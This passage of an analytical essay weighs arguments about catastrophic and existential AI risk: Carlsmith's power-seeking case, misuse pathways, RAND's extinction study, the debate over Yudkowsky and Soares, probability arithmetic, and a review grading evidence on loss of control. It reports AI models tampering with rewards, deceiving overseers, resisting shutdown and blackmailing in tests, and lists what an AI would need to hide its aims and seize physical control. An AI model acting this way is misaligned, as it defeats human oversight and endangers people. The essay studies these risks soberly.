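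His third claim may also be stronger than Carlsmith needs. It concerns a wide range of agents, whereas Carlsmith's premises require only that *some* deployed systems seek power and that their combined effect grows beyond human control. But if most systems behaved well, they might help people stop the few that didn't, which would make the fifth premise less likely. Either way, Thorstad has found a real gap, because showing that power would be useful to a system doesn't show how far the system would go to get it.

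### Misuse and how to draw a pathway

In a catastrophe through misuse, a person wants to cause mass harm, so the AI system does not need a goal of its own. AI gives this person an ability they lack, but they still have to overcome any obstacles that AI doesn't remove. Then the defences have to fail, including the police, the developer's safeguards and, in a biological attack, public health services. Finally, the harm has to reach a very large scale, which most attacks do not.

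Chin (2025), in *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks*, offers a standard way to draw such a chain. Chin complains that people mostly describe catastrophic risks from AI in vague terms, and maps out six of them:

- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons;
- cyberattacks;
- sudden loss of control, in which people can no longer reliably predict, steer or correct an AI system;
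- gradual loss of control;
- environmental damage;
- conflict between states.

Each map starts with a hazard, which is a potential source of harm, that leads to an event with consequences. In the weapons case, the hazard is an AI model with relevant capabilities, the event is the release of a weapon, and the consequence is mass injury and death. Chin then adds the other necessary conditions, such as a malicious user, and draws the result as a flowchart with an arrow for every step. Treating the capability as the hazard lets developers measure it before anyone misuses it. This approach is also compatible with the same capability being one that may help medical researchers.

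The arrows show where somebody could intervene. A developer can check who its customers are, look for malicious use and protect its models against theft. Chin distinguishes linear chains from those in which small failures interact. In a tightly optimised supply chain, for example, a minor disruption might spread until the whole system fails. The trigger is small, as in the butterfly effect, but an engineer can find out in advance that the system has no slack, whichever disruption sets off the failure.

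Chin also sorts the six risks by features such as whether the harm is intentional. The sorting isn't always convincing. For example, Chin classes weapons of mass destruction as a risk whose consequences fall mainly on the people directly involved, which seems a poor description of an attack on a city.

Each arrow in a flowchart needs its own evidence, because even an unlikely chain of events, such as the email leading to war, can be drawn as a flowchart. In the misuse diagram, evidence about what a model can do supports one arrow, and evidence about how often people attempt such attacks supports another.

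If an attack requires both planning and skilled practical work, and AI helps only with the planning, the added risk depends on who has the practical skill. In a hypothetical group of 1,000 people who want to carry out such an attack, 10 could do the planning without AI and 500 could with it. If one person in 100 can do the practical work, whether or not they can plan, the expected number who can do both rises from 0.1 to 5. But if the only people with the practical skill are among the 10 who could already plan, AI doesn't increase that number. A test that measures only planning would give the same result in both cases.

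Experts disagree about how large this obstacle is. In *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, a paper for the research organisation RAND, Brent and McKelvey (2025) challenge the importance of tacit knowledge, the hands-on skill that supposedly can't be learned from instructions. They argue that safety assessments that rely on it may give false reassurance. If they are right, the misuse argument no longer depends on its weakest step, and preventing a catastrophe depends more on the defences.

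### From disaster to extinction

Even a complete pathway to disaster may stop well short of human extinction. In *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) examine possible pathways by asking which barrier would have to fail at each stage. They do not estimate probabilities. In their outline of a sudden catastrophe, an AI-related failure has real-world effects, the effects spread widely, people fail to stop them, civilisation suffers a catastrophe, and then survival or recovery fails.

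They insist that every step needs its own argument: "Evidence supporting one step does not automatically support the entire pathway." If a pathway has five independent steps, each with a probability of one half, the probability of the whole is about 3%. An experiment that made one step certain would double this to about 6%. That is a substantial change, but it would not prove the whole pathway, because the other four steps would remain as doubtful as before.

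The outcome an argument predicts matters as much as the steps it names. Sienicki and Sienicki distinguish human extinction from two other permanent losses: a collapse from which civilisation never recovers, and disempowerment, in which people may live on in comfort but have no real influence over the future. Disempowerment might happen gradually, without any single disaster. Carlsmith's argument ends in disempowerment, so evidence that some people would survive any attack does not refute it. Extinction is harder to argue for, because people live all over the world in very different conditions, and anyone who predicts it has to explain why none of them would adapt and survive.

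RAND examined that harder case in its 2025 report *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence*. Michael Vermeer, who proposed the project, describes it in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* His team was a scientist, an engineer and a mathematician, all sceptical about AI extinction risk. They hypothesised that nobody could describe a scenario in which AI is conclusively an extinction threat, and tried to disprove this by examining three routes.

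They judged that nuclear war would probably not kill everyone, even if AI launched all of the more than 12,000 warheads in the world. The fires would produce less ash than the impact that killed the dinosaurs, and there are too few warheads to irradiate all the farmland. Some people would survive and could rebuild the population.

The team considered engineered pandemics a plausible extinction threat, but its reasoning shows that even an extreme disaster could fall far short of extinction. A disease that killed 99.99% of people would leave more than 800,000 alive, and Vermeer thinks a few thousand could eventually revive the species. The disease would have to kill more than 99.9999% of eight billion people to leave fewer than 5,000 survivors. Communities would isolate themselves once they understood the danger, making the last survivors the hardest to reach, and AI would have to find a way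 to kill them too.

On the third route, the team found that people could survive ordinary climate change, if necessary by moving towards the poles. But much more powerful greenhouse gases exist, and enough of them could make the whole planet uninhabitable. Producing that much would take a large industrial operation that escaped international monitoring.

According to Vermeer, an AI system would have to do four things for any of these routes to work. It would have to acquire the objective of causing extinction, gain control of the necessary physical systems, persuade people to help while hiding what it was doing, and keep operating without human support after society collapsed so that it could complete the extinction. None of the scenarios could happen by accident, which makes them very different from butterfly-effect risk. Vermeer concluded that it would be immensely difficult for an AI to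 cause human extinction, but that the idea was not absurd.

The RAND team examined whether AI could wipe out humanity, not whether it would try. But a person could give an AI that goal. The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* (2025) describes part of the danger as an AI system that somebody has programmed to cause devastation. The team also considered only recognised threats, and a very capable system might find a route that nobody has thought of. Whether a warning has to describe such a route in advance is a separate dispute. Because the team considered only the death of every human, its findings don't rule out disasters that would kill billions.

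*Yes RAND, AI could really cause human extinction*, a reply on the forum LessWrong, disputes the study's conclusions. One commenter complained that the reply "could have done with a concrete example". Another proposed asking sceptics how many people AI could kill at most, since any answer above zero would get them thinking more specifically. That may help start a conversation, but a number doesn't explain how AI would kill people. The RAND team at least named the obstacles, so a critic who thinks AI could overcome them can say how.

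### Checkpoints on the way

In *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk*, a 2023 essay in *Noema*, Richards, Agüera y Arcas and colleagues use a list of steps to argue for worrying less that humanity will be wiped out by a rogue superintelligence, an AI better than people at almost every mental task. They don't deny that AI could kill millions of people, and they mention unexpected behaviour by AI in a nuclear strike system, which they think is more likely to come from a flawed system than a brilliant one. They grant for the sake of argument that a superintelligence could exist.

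Supporters of the claim often appeal to nature, where more intelligent species supposedly drive out less intelligent ones. In the shorter version of his report, Carlsmith similarly describes AI developers as learning to build "something akin to a second advanced species". The essay counters that intelligence has seldom decided which species die out. In the Late Devonian, for example, the spread of plants changed the atmosphere and may have helped kill three-quarters of all species, many of them surely more intelligent than plants.

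This is a good objection to the claim that the more intelligent species always wins, but Carlsmith's argument doesn't depend on that claim. He called the comparison with humans and chimpanzees "far from airtight", since chimpanzees are cleverer than mice but have never controlled the fate of mice. The Devonian example also shows that one group of organisms can destroy others by changing the environment, without intelligence or hostility.

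The essay itself argues that a superintelligence would presumably want to keep people alive because they provide its electricity, chips and data centres. It could do without them only if mining, shipping, power plants and chip factories all ran automatically. Richards and colleagues thought this unlikely for the foreseeable future, partly because robotics was advancing much more slowly than software. They described each major step towards full automation as a "natural checkpoint" at which people could intervene. Handing AI control of weapons of mass destruction would be another such checkpoint.

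RAND's fourth requirement, that AI keep operating without people, supports this part of the essay. But AI's dependence on people may not last, and companies and governments have reasons to reduce it that are unrelated to superintelligence. A firm that automates its factories can undercut one that doesn't, and an army may hand over more decisions to AI because it expects its rivals to do the same. A system that still needed human workers would have a reason not to kill them, but it might control them, and Carlsmith's conclusion would then be true even if nobody died.

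A checkpoint is useful only if people notice they have reached it and can still stop. The change from a partly to a fully automated economy may have no obvious boundary, and by the time everyone agreed it had happened, many businesses might depend on it. A system that could plan might also hide its intentions until it was difficult to intervene. The essay suggests that training people to recognise manipulation would help. It probably would, but the essay gives no evidence that it would be enough against a system much cleverer than the people it was trying to fool.

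Still, the checkpoints make the essay's scepticism testable. If chip factories, power plants and mines came to run without people and nobody intervened, the essay would lose its main reason for reassurance. The argument that people will step in also depends on a series of steps, which need as much support as the steps in the arguments for catastrophe.

| Argument | Named steps | Weakest step | Observable sign |
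|---|---|---|---|
| Power-seeking AI (Carlsmith) | Capable planning systems become possible; companies have strong incentives to build them; alignment is hard; some systems do great damage by seeking power; humanity loses control; the loss is an existential catastrophe | Growth from a costly failure to permanent loss of control | AI systems gain money, computing power or access that nobody authorised, and people fail to take it back |
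| Misuse of AI (Chin) | Someone intends mass harm; AI adds a capability; he overcomes the remaining obstacles; defences fail; many people die | The obstacles that AI does not remove | In safe tests, untrained people with AI complete whole tasks that similar people without it cannot |
| Deliberate extinction by AI (RAND, in Scientific American) | AI acquires the objective; it controls the physical means; it gets human help and stays hidden; it keeps operating after society collapses | Killing the last isolated survivors without human support | Power plants, factories and repairs run for long periods without people |
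| Reassurance from checkpoints (Richards and colleagues) | AI depends on people; full automation takes a long time; people notice each checkpoint; they intervene | Intervention in time | A company or government reaches a checkpoint and either stops or carries on |

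## Must a risk argument say how the catastrophe would happen?

The RAND team could examine only routes to extinction that somebody had already thought of. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that someone warning about AI need not name the route. As Quirk reports in *Is It Cringe To Believe AI Will Kill Us All?*, they begin by separating "hard calls" from "easy calls". Nobody can predict the next winning lottery numbers, but your ticket will almost certainly lose. Likewise, the ice cube you drop into hot water will melt, though nobody can predict where each of its molecules will be ten minutes later. They think it is a hard call how a superintelligent AI would defeat humanity, but an easy call that it could.

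If they are right, a sceptic who shows that one particular plague or cyberattack would fail has refuted only a guess about the moves.

### Knowing the result but not the moves

Yudkowsky had made the same argument with chess in his 2008 essay *Belief in Intelligence*. He imagined Garry Kasparov playing a lesser grandmaster, "Mr. G". Yudkowsky wasn't good enough at chess to predict either player's moves, and in any position he would have guessed the same move for both. He still expected Kasparov to win, and this was a real prediction because a draw or a loss would have refuted it. Similarly, a passenger in a strange city can't predict which way her friend will turn at each junction, but she can predict that they will reach the airport.

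Yudkowsky said such predictions rest on knowing what Kasparov was trying to achieve and believing that he could achieve it. One reader of the essay added that this belief came from Kasparov's record of beating ordinary masters. The same reader saw nothing mysterious in this, since if you set a thermostat to 20°C, you can predict the temperature of the room without knowing when the heating will come on.

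You will probably lose the lottery because almost all the possible draws are losing ones and each is equally likely, not because anyone is steering the draw to make you lose.

The book's case about AI needs both kinds of support. Quirk searched it for "easy calls" and found, among others, that a superintelligence could defeat humanity and that it would use up the Earth and leave no survivors. Quirk accepts the first claim and is less persuaded of the second. The comparison with chess bears mainly on the first, because Kasparov is already trying to beat his opponent, and it is disputed whether an AI system would be trying to defeat us.

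Yudkowsky and Soares can't fill this gap by pointing to a known goal, as they could in chess, because they think the preferences of a mature AI are "practically impossible to predict". They compare training an AI with evolution, which shaped our ancestors' appetites in a world without ice cream. They argue instead that very few of the preferences an AI might end up with would match ours. This resembles the lottery argument, but an AI's goals are not random, because developers train it towards some goals and away from others. The argument therefore works only if the goals that training produces usually differ from the intended ones by enough to be fatal.

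Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, dispute this step of the argument. They argue that nobody concludes that a colleague who brings home-made cookies to the office is a poisoner, even though one could say that most of the possible motives for sharing cookies are not generous. They also reject the comparison between training and evolution, because evolution can select only genes and can't directly control what an animal learns during its life, while training directly adjusts every connection in an artificial network. They think training is closer to raising a child in a culture that condemns lending at interest, where the child will very probably come to condemn it too. They run an AI company and so have a stake in the answer, but that doesn't affect whether their objection is sound.

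### What an extra queen is worth

Whether a superintelligence could win also depends on more than intelligence. The AI safety educator Robert Miles has compared humanity fighting an advanced AI to an amateur playing a grandmaster, and concluded that going into the details was pointless. The blogger titotal, in *When do "brains beat brawn" in Chess?*, tested the comparison by playing Stockfish, a chess program far stronger than any human. With equal pieces, titotal's rating implied about one win in 1.3 million games. When Stockfish started without its queen, titotal won nine games out of ten. Without its two bishops, Stockfish lost about half the time. Without one rook, titotal needed about 50 games to beat it once.

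So greater skill decides the outcome only if the less skilled side's other advantages are small enough. In a conflict with an AI system, people might start with all the armies and power stations, and the buildings that house the AI's computers. But titotal concedes that real conflicts involve secrets, new technology and betrayal, all of which favour the cleverer side. One reader replied that a malevolent AI would not reveal itself while it was weak, so people might never get to use their advantages.

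Even in chess, the value of an extra queen isn't fixed. Programmers have trained a version of the chess program Leela to play with missing pieces. *Some data from LeelaPieceOdds* reports that it overcomes the handicap more often than not, and that the version that plays without a queen nearly always beats the essay's author. Chess players know this from playing the games, but there is no record of conflicts between humanity and a superintelligence from which to estimate how large an advantage people would need.

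Yudkowsky and Soares are therefore right that people can warn of a catastrophe without specifying the AI's moves. They still have to explain why the AI would be working against us, why its abilities would outweigh our advantages, and why we would not stop it before that point. These are steps in a pathway, though more abstract than "the AI designs a virus". Easy calls can also be wrong. In their last chapter, Yudkowsky and Soares mention, as a reason for hope, that Vesna Vulović survived a 1972 plane crash in which her death would have been an easy call.

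### Is total uncertainty reassuring?

Quirk was persuaded by a more modest point in the book, that even a reader who can't judge the whole argument can see it isn't an easy call that everything will be fine. The economist Tyler Cowen drew a different lesson from the same uncertainty in *Existential risk, AI, and the inevitable turn in human history* (2023). He wrote that nobody at the beginning of printing had any real idea of the changes it would bring. It helped bring about the scientific and industrial revolutions, and it also brought the writings of Lenin and Hitler. He thought nobody could foresee AI's longer-term effects either, and recommended "radical agnosticism", on which "all specific scenarios are pretty unlikely". He added that people who keep arguing about the future talk themselves into pessimism, because destruction is much easier to describe than a coherent changed world.

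Cowen's premise doesn't make catastrophe unlikely. Any particular game between Kasparov and Mr. G is extremely improbable, yet Kasparov would win nearly every time. The risk is the combined probability of all the scenarios that end in catastrophe, which could be close to zero or close to one even if each scenario is very unlikely. Cowen's remark about pessimism is a good reason to distrust a gloomy estimate that rests on how easily gloomy thoughts came to mind, but we can't use it to work out what the estimate should be.

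The blogger Scott Alexander replied in *MR Tries The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy*. The fallacy is to argue that because a situation is completely uncertain, it will be fine. If astronomers saw a 100-mile-long alien starship approaching the Earth, people would have no idea what was going to happen, but they wouldn't call that a reason to relax.

He considers three ways to rescue Cowen's argument:

- Humanity has made perhaps a hundred major inventions and none has killed everyone, so we should start from a probability near zero. Alexander answers that a more intelligent species has replaced its predecessor about a dozen times in human ancestry, which would suggest a probability near 100%. Neither comparison is obviously the right one, and some of those predecessors may have evolved into their successors instead of losing to them.
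- Extinction is only one of a hundred possible outcomes, so its probability is 1%. But the starship might bring missionaries, scientists or traders in uranium, and anyone who thinks of another hundred visitors does not halve the danger.
- Nobody has proved the danger, so we should treat it as zero. Alexander recalls doctors who said there was no evidence that the new coronavirus could spread between people, when nobody had yet studied whether it could.

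These replies succeed, but we would know more about the starship than Alexander suggests. Its builders can cross interstellar space, so they could probably do a great deal to us if they wished. The starship alarms us because we know this about their power, even though we don't know their purpose. A butterfly's effect on next year's weather is just as unpredictable, but people don't take precautions against it. The example therefore supports worrying about AI to the extent that we have reason to expect AI systems of comparable power.

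It also doesn't tell us how much to worry. Alexander put the chance that AI would cause human extinction at 33%, which he said came from thinking about the question a lot. He also claimed that anyone totally uncertain about a statement should give it a probability of 50%. This can't be right for every statement, because "AI will kill everyone", "AI will rule over us kindly" and "AI will never amount to much" exclude one another, so they can't all have a probability of 50%. Yudkowsky had made fun of similar reasoning in *Disjunctions, Antipredictions, Etc*, where a man in a news story puts his chance of winning the lottery at "fifty-fifty" because he either wins or doesn't.

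Alexander's summary also leaves out one of Cowen's arguments. Cowen expected a large amount of harm from AI, but he thought the long calm most Americans had lived through was ending with or without it, so there was no safe "ongoing stasis" to choose instead. It is fair to compare AI with its alternative, as Hansson's test of alternative causes requires. But to pass that test, Cowen would have to show that a world with slower AI is about as likely to end in catastrophe, and he offers only brief remarks about China, weak international institutions and AI's help with other dangers. He also expected the good to outweigh the bad considerably, but if nobody can foresee even the medium-term results of such a technology, that forecast is as doubtful as the pessimists'.

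### Can anyone test the claim?

The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen had a different complaint. In *Why AI Will Save the World*, a June 2023 essay from Andreessen Horowitz, he asked people who warn of catastrophe, "What is the testable hypothesis? What would falsify the hypothesis?" He also asked how we would know we were entering a danger zone. He said these questions went mostly unanswered, apart from "You can't prove it won't happen!", and called their position non-scientific.

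This is a good objection to an argument that catastrophe is merely possible, but it is less damaging to a claim whose parts can be checked separately. An engineer who says that a bridge will collapse under a certain load can support the claim by testing samples of its steel before any collapse. Likewise, Carlsmith's premises about incentives and training have some implications for what we should see before any catastrophe. A warning that predicts only the endpoint can't be tested this way, which is a serious drawback when nobody could learn from the result.

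A post on the forum LessWrong, *The unfalsifiable belief in doomsday superintelligence*, complains that whenever someone rebuts one proposed path to extinction, someone proposes another. One reply points to Carlsmith's report and adds that evidence can lower the probability of a claim even if nothing could refute it outright. That is true, but believers have to say which evidence would lower the probability, preferably in advance.

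Barnett and colleagues argue that Yudkowsky and Soares's theory is unfalsifiable in practice because it makes predictions only about future superintelligent systems. Yudkowsky and Soares do cite existing systems, including an AI model that blackmailed people in a test and a chatbot that praised Hitler, and say this behaviour is what one would expect if AIs had "alien drives". Barnett and colleagues reply that blackmail and antisemitism are human failings. If the misbehaviour fits both sides' theories, a better test would be a behaviour that one side expects and the other rules out.

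The two sides disagree about an observable step. Yudkowsky and Soares think there will be a sharp line between AI that is too weak to resist correction and AI that would win any conflict, and that safety methods must therefore work on the first try. Barnett and colleagues expect a long middle period, in which AI would be like Microsoft, which would be hard to shut down but can't take over the world. If they are right, we should see AI systems resisting control in limited ways, and developers correcting the fault in the next version before it becomes much more dangerous.

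Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026), in *Why They Disagree*, found a similar pattern in interviews from the Lex Fridman podcast. They used AI models to break each speaker's reasoning into premises and to compare optimists with pessimists about existential risk. The two sides disagreed mainly about forecasts and about what causes what, and seldom about present facts. The computer scientists Yann LeCun and Roman Yampolskiy, for example, agreed on the state of the technology and agreed that human extinction was unacceptable. They disagreed about how soon AI would become much more capable and whether people could recover from its failures.

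Andreessen's questions apply to optimists too. He wrote that AI "will not destroy the world", and he also needs to say what we would observe if that were false.

### Long chains and many routes

Naming steps has a cost of its own, because it can make a story seem more probable than it is. Compare two predictions:

- An AI company will lose control of one of its systems.
- An AI company will lose control of one of its systems during a routine update, and the system will copy itself to a data centre in Norway.

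The second can't be more probable than the first, because whenever the second comes true, the first does too. It may still feel more likely because it is easier to picture. Psychologists call judging it more likely the conjunction fallacy. Readers could make this mistake with the second part of Yudkowsky and Soares's book, which tells the story of an invented AI called Sable. The story's vividness is no reason to believe the book's conclusion. Quirk worries about the opposite mistake, that readers will dispute details of the story and think they have answered the whole argument.

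The effect of extra steps is larger than most people expect. If a catastrophe requires six steps and each has a probability of 80% once the earlier ones have happened, the probability of all six is

0.8⁶ ≈ 0.26.

Someone who finds every step likely should still think that this catastrophe probably won't happen.

Separate routes have the opposite effect. Suppose there are five independent routes to catastrophe, each with a probability of 2%. The probability that at least one of them leads there is one minus the probability that none does:

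1 − 0.98⁵ ≈ 0.096,

or about 10%. A critic could truthfully call each route very unlikely and still be wrong to dismiss the total.

The routes to an AI catastrophe are often not independent, because several may need the same first step. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a powerful AI system wants to seize control, and that if it does, each of five routes has a 20% chance of working. Each route taken alone still has a probability of 0.1 × 0.2 = 2%. But the probability that any of them works is now

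0.1 × (1 − 0.8⁵) ≈ 0.067,

or about 7%, and it can never exceed 10% however many routes we add.

Routes to catastrophe are also easy to invent. Fifty independent routes at 2% each would give a 1 − 0.98⁵⁰, or about 64%, chance of catastrophe. Someone could reach that figure by making up fifty stories and giving each a probability that merely sounds small, so each route needs its own reason for the 2%.

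Some people who worry about AI object that multiplying the probabilities of many steps understates the risk. They have a point if the person multiplying has judged each step separately. Six steps that each have an 80% probability on their own could have as much as an 80% probability of all happening, if whatever makes one true also makes the others true. If the first step has a probability of 80%, and its happening would raise each later one to 95%, the probability of all six is 0.8 × 0.95⁵ ≈ 0.62. That is more than twice the result of multiplying six separate 80% estimates, 0.8⁶ ≈ 0.26.

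The correction can also lower the estimate. If an early step is a visible disaster, governments may respond, making the last step less likely than it seemed when considered alone. Multiplying the probabilities is correct as long as each one is conditional on the earlier steps, but the product is the probability of only one pathway. If the five independent 2% routes are also independent of the original six-step chain, including them raises the total from 26% to about 33%.

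The number of premises also doesn't show which side has the weaker case. Koçak and colleagues found that pessimistic conclusions on the podcast rested on 5.85 premises on average and optimistic ones on 5.47. If each premise independently had an 80% chance of being true, the chance that all of them were true would be about 27% for the pessimistic conclusions and 30% for the optimistic ones. But many of the premises were definitions or facts that hardly anyone disputes, so they shouldn't all count as uncertain steps.

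### Listing the ways to survive

Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, in *AI Survival Stories*, turn the problem round. People who hear a story of destruction naturally point out how speculative it is. These philosophers therefore ask how humanity would survive, and find that such stories can be just as speculative. They start from two premises, that AI systems will become extremely powerful and that if they do, they will destroy humanity. "Destroy" here covers extinction, near-extinction and the loss of people's ability to make meaningful choices, but not a world in which AIs govern and leave people a good deal of personal freedom. Humanity survives if either premise fails, and they describe four main ways this could happen:

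- **Technical plateau.** Scientific obstacles stop AI from becoming powerful enough. Recent progress and the money behind it count against this, and even AIs no cleverer than people might be dangerous if millions of them ran the economy and the weapons.
- **Cultural plateau.** Humanity bans the research. Every country would have to give up something valuable and trust its rivals to do the same, though a frightening accident might bring them to agree.
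- **Alignment.** Powerful AIs have goals that give them no reason to destroy us. They need not be saints, and an interest in pure mathematics might do, but they may still compete with people for resources.
- **Oversight.** People reliably detect and disable any AI that wants to destroy them. This would have to keep working for thousands of years. A yearly risk of only 0.1% would add up to about 63% over a thousand years.

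Cappelen and colleagues treat the four stories as layers of protection, like slices of Swiss cheese with holes in different places. Humanity perishes only if all four layers fail, so the probability of destruction is the product of each layer's chance of failing given that the earlier ones have failed. If every layer has a 50% chance of working, the result is 0.5⁴, or 6.25%. At 10% each it is about 66%, and at 90% each it is one in 10,000. Someone who has most faith in alignment and gives the four stories 10%, 20%, 50% and 40%, in the order above, gets 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.6, or 21.6%.

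They conclude that anyone who wants to rule out a significant risk must be unreasonably confident in these stories. The confidence required depends on what counts as significant. If all four layers are equally reliable, each needs about a 68% chance of working to bring the risk below 1%, which doesn't seem wildly optimistic. To bring the risk below one in a million, each needs about a 97% chance, and few people could defend that figure for all four layers.

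The result also depends on how finely we divide the stories, as it did with the steps of a single pathway. Eight layers with a 50% chance each would reduce 6.25% to 0.4%. Cappelen and colleagues say that their approach puts the burden of proof on sceptics, but it does so by starting from the premise that powerful AI destroys humanity unless something prevents it. If we asked someone to list the ways humanity might survive a routine email, she would not owe us an answer, because we have given her no reason to think that emails usually end in war. Sceptics need to supply a survival story only to the extent that the argument for the danger already has support.

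The philosopher Kate Vredenburgh's reply accepts much of this approach but disputes that one successful layer is enough. One layer may be enough if the danger is an abrupt attack by a powerful agent, but not if ordinary AI gradually makes connected institutions more fragile, as banks became before the financial crisis, because a technical plateau would leave all of that AI in use. In the example with four 50% layers, suppose that a technical plateau still leaves a 4% risk of such a collapse. The total risk is then 0.0625 + 0.5 × 0.04, or about 8%. Vredenburgh would also count a world in which competition with AIs leaves people alive and free but very badly off, which the four stories leave out.

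The approach has the advantage that each story suggests a different policy. Someone who relies on oversight should fund better monitoring, while someone who relies on a ban should prepare to use the first serious accident. Vredenburgh points out a moral difficulty with the second plan, which is that a regulator who deliberately keeps safety rules weak in the hope of a useful accident would be using the accident's victims as a mere means.

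### Catastrophes nobody has listed

Survival stories do not require a complete list of dangers, but an insurer or a regulator may need to estimate losses from particular ones. In *Dark Speculation*, Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues (2025) propose a way to lengthen the list. They sort catastrophic events into those that have happened, those imagined but never seen, and those nobody has imagined. Analysts tend to estimate the future from the first group alone, which Carpenter and colleagues call the Lucretius problem. They worry more about the third group, because nobody can give a probability to an event that nobody has described.

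They borrow a simple model from insurance. If N(t) is the number of catastrophes up to time t, and Zᵢ is the loss from the i-th of them, the total loss is

X(t) = Z₁ + Z₂ + … + Z_N(t).

Suppose AI failures costing $1 billion have happened about once every ten years, and experts can imagine a $40 billion failure that might happen once in 200 years. The first kind adds $100 million a year to the expected loss, and the second adds $200 million. An analyst who used only the historical record would miss two-thirds of the $300 million total, and neither figure would include failures that no one has imagined yet.

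Under the proposal, one team writes detailed scenarios and a separate team of insurance underwriters estimates how likely and how costly each would be. The two teams repeat the process so that more events move from the unimagined group to the imagined one. The American government's terrorism insurance programme already does something similar. It has asked insurers to estimate their losses from a car bomb that spreads radioactive caesium over Atlanta, and specified the street corner, the time of day and the wind.

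A bomb on that exact corner at eleven o'clock on that particular Tuesday is almost impossible, but the details let an insurer work out which buildings would be contaminated and what the claims would cost. An underwriter therefore has to use the story to estimate the damage, and then ask how likely *any* attack of that general kind is. Judging the danger by the likelihood of the exact story would make it look far too small, or much too large if the underwriter were swayed by the vivid details. Carpenter and colleagues want the team that writes the story to be independent of the team that estimates the probability, which should make it harder for writers to assign a high probability to a story because it is gripping. They hope that the process will temper excessive pessimism as well as complacency.

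The proposal can't remove the third group, and the length of a list doesn't show how much is missing from it. The proposal also doesn't show how much an AI system changes the risk, which a government needs to know to decide about AI. For that, the underwriters would have to price each scenario twice, with the AI system in use and without it.

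## How strong is the evidence for the steps?

An underwriter pricing an AI scenario would need evidence for every step in it, but most published experiments show only that a step can happen. If an experimenter gets an AI model to lie to its developers in a laboratory, she has shown that a model can deceive people, but not that models do so in ordinary use, because she may have created unusual conditions that prompted the lie. Even if models lied to their users every day, this might not bring them closer to taking power, so she would also need evidence that deception leads to the next step in the pathway.

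### Nineteen studies of loss of control

Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, graded 19 studies by the quality of their evidence. They focused on systems that seek power and resist correction without anyone intending it, and excluded cases where people gradually hand over decisions to AI.

From the arguments of Carlsmith and others they took eight properties that a system might need in order to escape control. For each study of a property, they asked about three kinds of validity:

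- **Construct validity:** does the test measure what it is supposed to measure? A model may answer questions about itself correctly only because it saw them in training.
- **Content validity:** does the test cover the whole property? A test of whether a model resists shutdown doesn't reveal whether it would quietly gather resources.
- **External validity:** would the result hold outside the experiment?

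Three of the researchers independently scored each kind of validity in a study as reasonable, cautionary or insufficient, and the majority decided. A study with even one "insufficient" counted as speculative. Otherwise, a study with mostly cautionary scores made the property "weakly plausible" or "weakly implausible", depending on its result, and one with mostly reasonable scores made it "highly plausible" or "highly implausible". A property then took the grade of its best studies, unless the opposing evidence was about as strong.

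Some studies tested several properties, so there were 25 gradings, 20 of evidence for a property and five of evidence against one.

| Property | Meaning | Studies for and against | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agency | Making and carrying out plans without supervision | 3 for, 0 against | Weakly plausible |
| Autonomous replication | Creating and maintaining copies of itself | 1 for, 1 against | Speculative |
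| Goal misgeneralization | Learning a goal that fits the training but not later use | 1 for, 0 against | Weakly plausible |
| Persuasion | Changing people's minds | 2 for, 0 against | Weakly plausible |
| Reward hacking | Exploiting flaws in the rewards used to train it | 2 for, 0 against | Weakly plausible |
| Self-preservation | Resisting shutdown | 2 for, 0 against | Weakly plausible |
| Situational awareness | Knowing what it is and what situation it is in, and acting on this | 3 for, 3 against | Weakly implausible |
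| Strategic deception | Creating false beliefs in others to get some result | 6 for, 1 against | Weakly plausible |

Uuk and colleagues summarise the evidence for loss of control as "weakly plausible". This grade describes the strength of the evidence, not the probability of loss of control. A blurred X-ray is weak evidence of a broken leg, but a break may still be very likely if the patient has just fallen off a roof. Similarly, readers who accept every grade in the table could still think loss of control likely or remote, depending on how convincing they find the theoretical reasons to expect it.

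No study earned a "reasonable" score for external validity. In *Sycophancy to Subterfuge* (2024), for example, Denison and colleagues trained models on a series of tasks that were increasingly easy to cheat at. Some of the models then tampered with their own rewards, although nobody had trained them to do that. They did so in fewer than 1% of trials, and further training did not get rid of the behavior. So reward hacking can spread from minor cheating to something more serious, but the experiment doesn't show how often this would happen in a model not trained on such a series.

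The evidence on self-preservation has a similar weakness. One experiment put 16 models in invented crises where a harmful act was the only way to preserve their goals, so a model may just have been solving the problem it was given. In another, models behaved differently when they thought nobody was monitoring them, but the difference was much smaller when the researchers removed explicit information about the threat to the models' values.

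The two studies of autonomous replication had conflicting results, but neither showed a model keeping copies of itself running without human help while obtaining money and computers and avoiding detection. A model might manage each task separately and still fail to complete the sequence.

### Why the grades don't add up to one estimate

Uuk and colleagues decline to combine the eight grades into an estimate for loss of control. The theories they draw on treat the properties as necessary contributors, but nobody knows whether a system with all eight would escape control. There is also no tested model of how the properties work together, and they may strengthen one another. For example, a system that can detect when people are testing it can deceive them more easily.

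The headline verdict of "weakly plausible" is therefore a little odd. If all eight properties are necessary, the case for loss of control can't be stronger than the case for the least supported property, situational awareness, which is graded weakly implausible. The verdict instead matches the typical grade in the table. Some of the properties may not be strictly necessary, though. For example, a system with direct control of important machinery might not need to persuade anyone.

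The grades also depend on how strict the graders are. With stricter scoring, six of the eight properties become speculative and only strategic deception remains weakly plausible. With more generous scoring, all eight are at least weakly plausible, and agency and strategic deception become highly plausible. Uuk and colleagues chose studies partly for their influence, which favours striking demonstrations over experiments that found nothing, but they point out that the evidence was still weak.

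They also think that researchers may be unable to get the best possible evidence for the most dangerous properties. For example, no responsible researcher would let a model escape to test whether it could. A low grade may therefore reflect the limits of safe testing, but being unable to run an experiment isn't evidence of danger.

The review's greatest limitation is its age. It covers systems available up to mid-2025, and models have become far more capable since then.

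### Incidents on real systems

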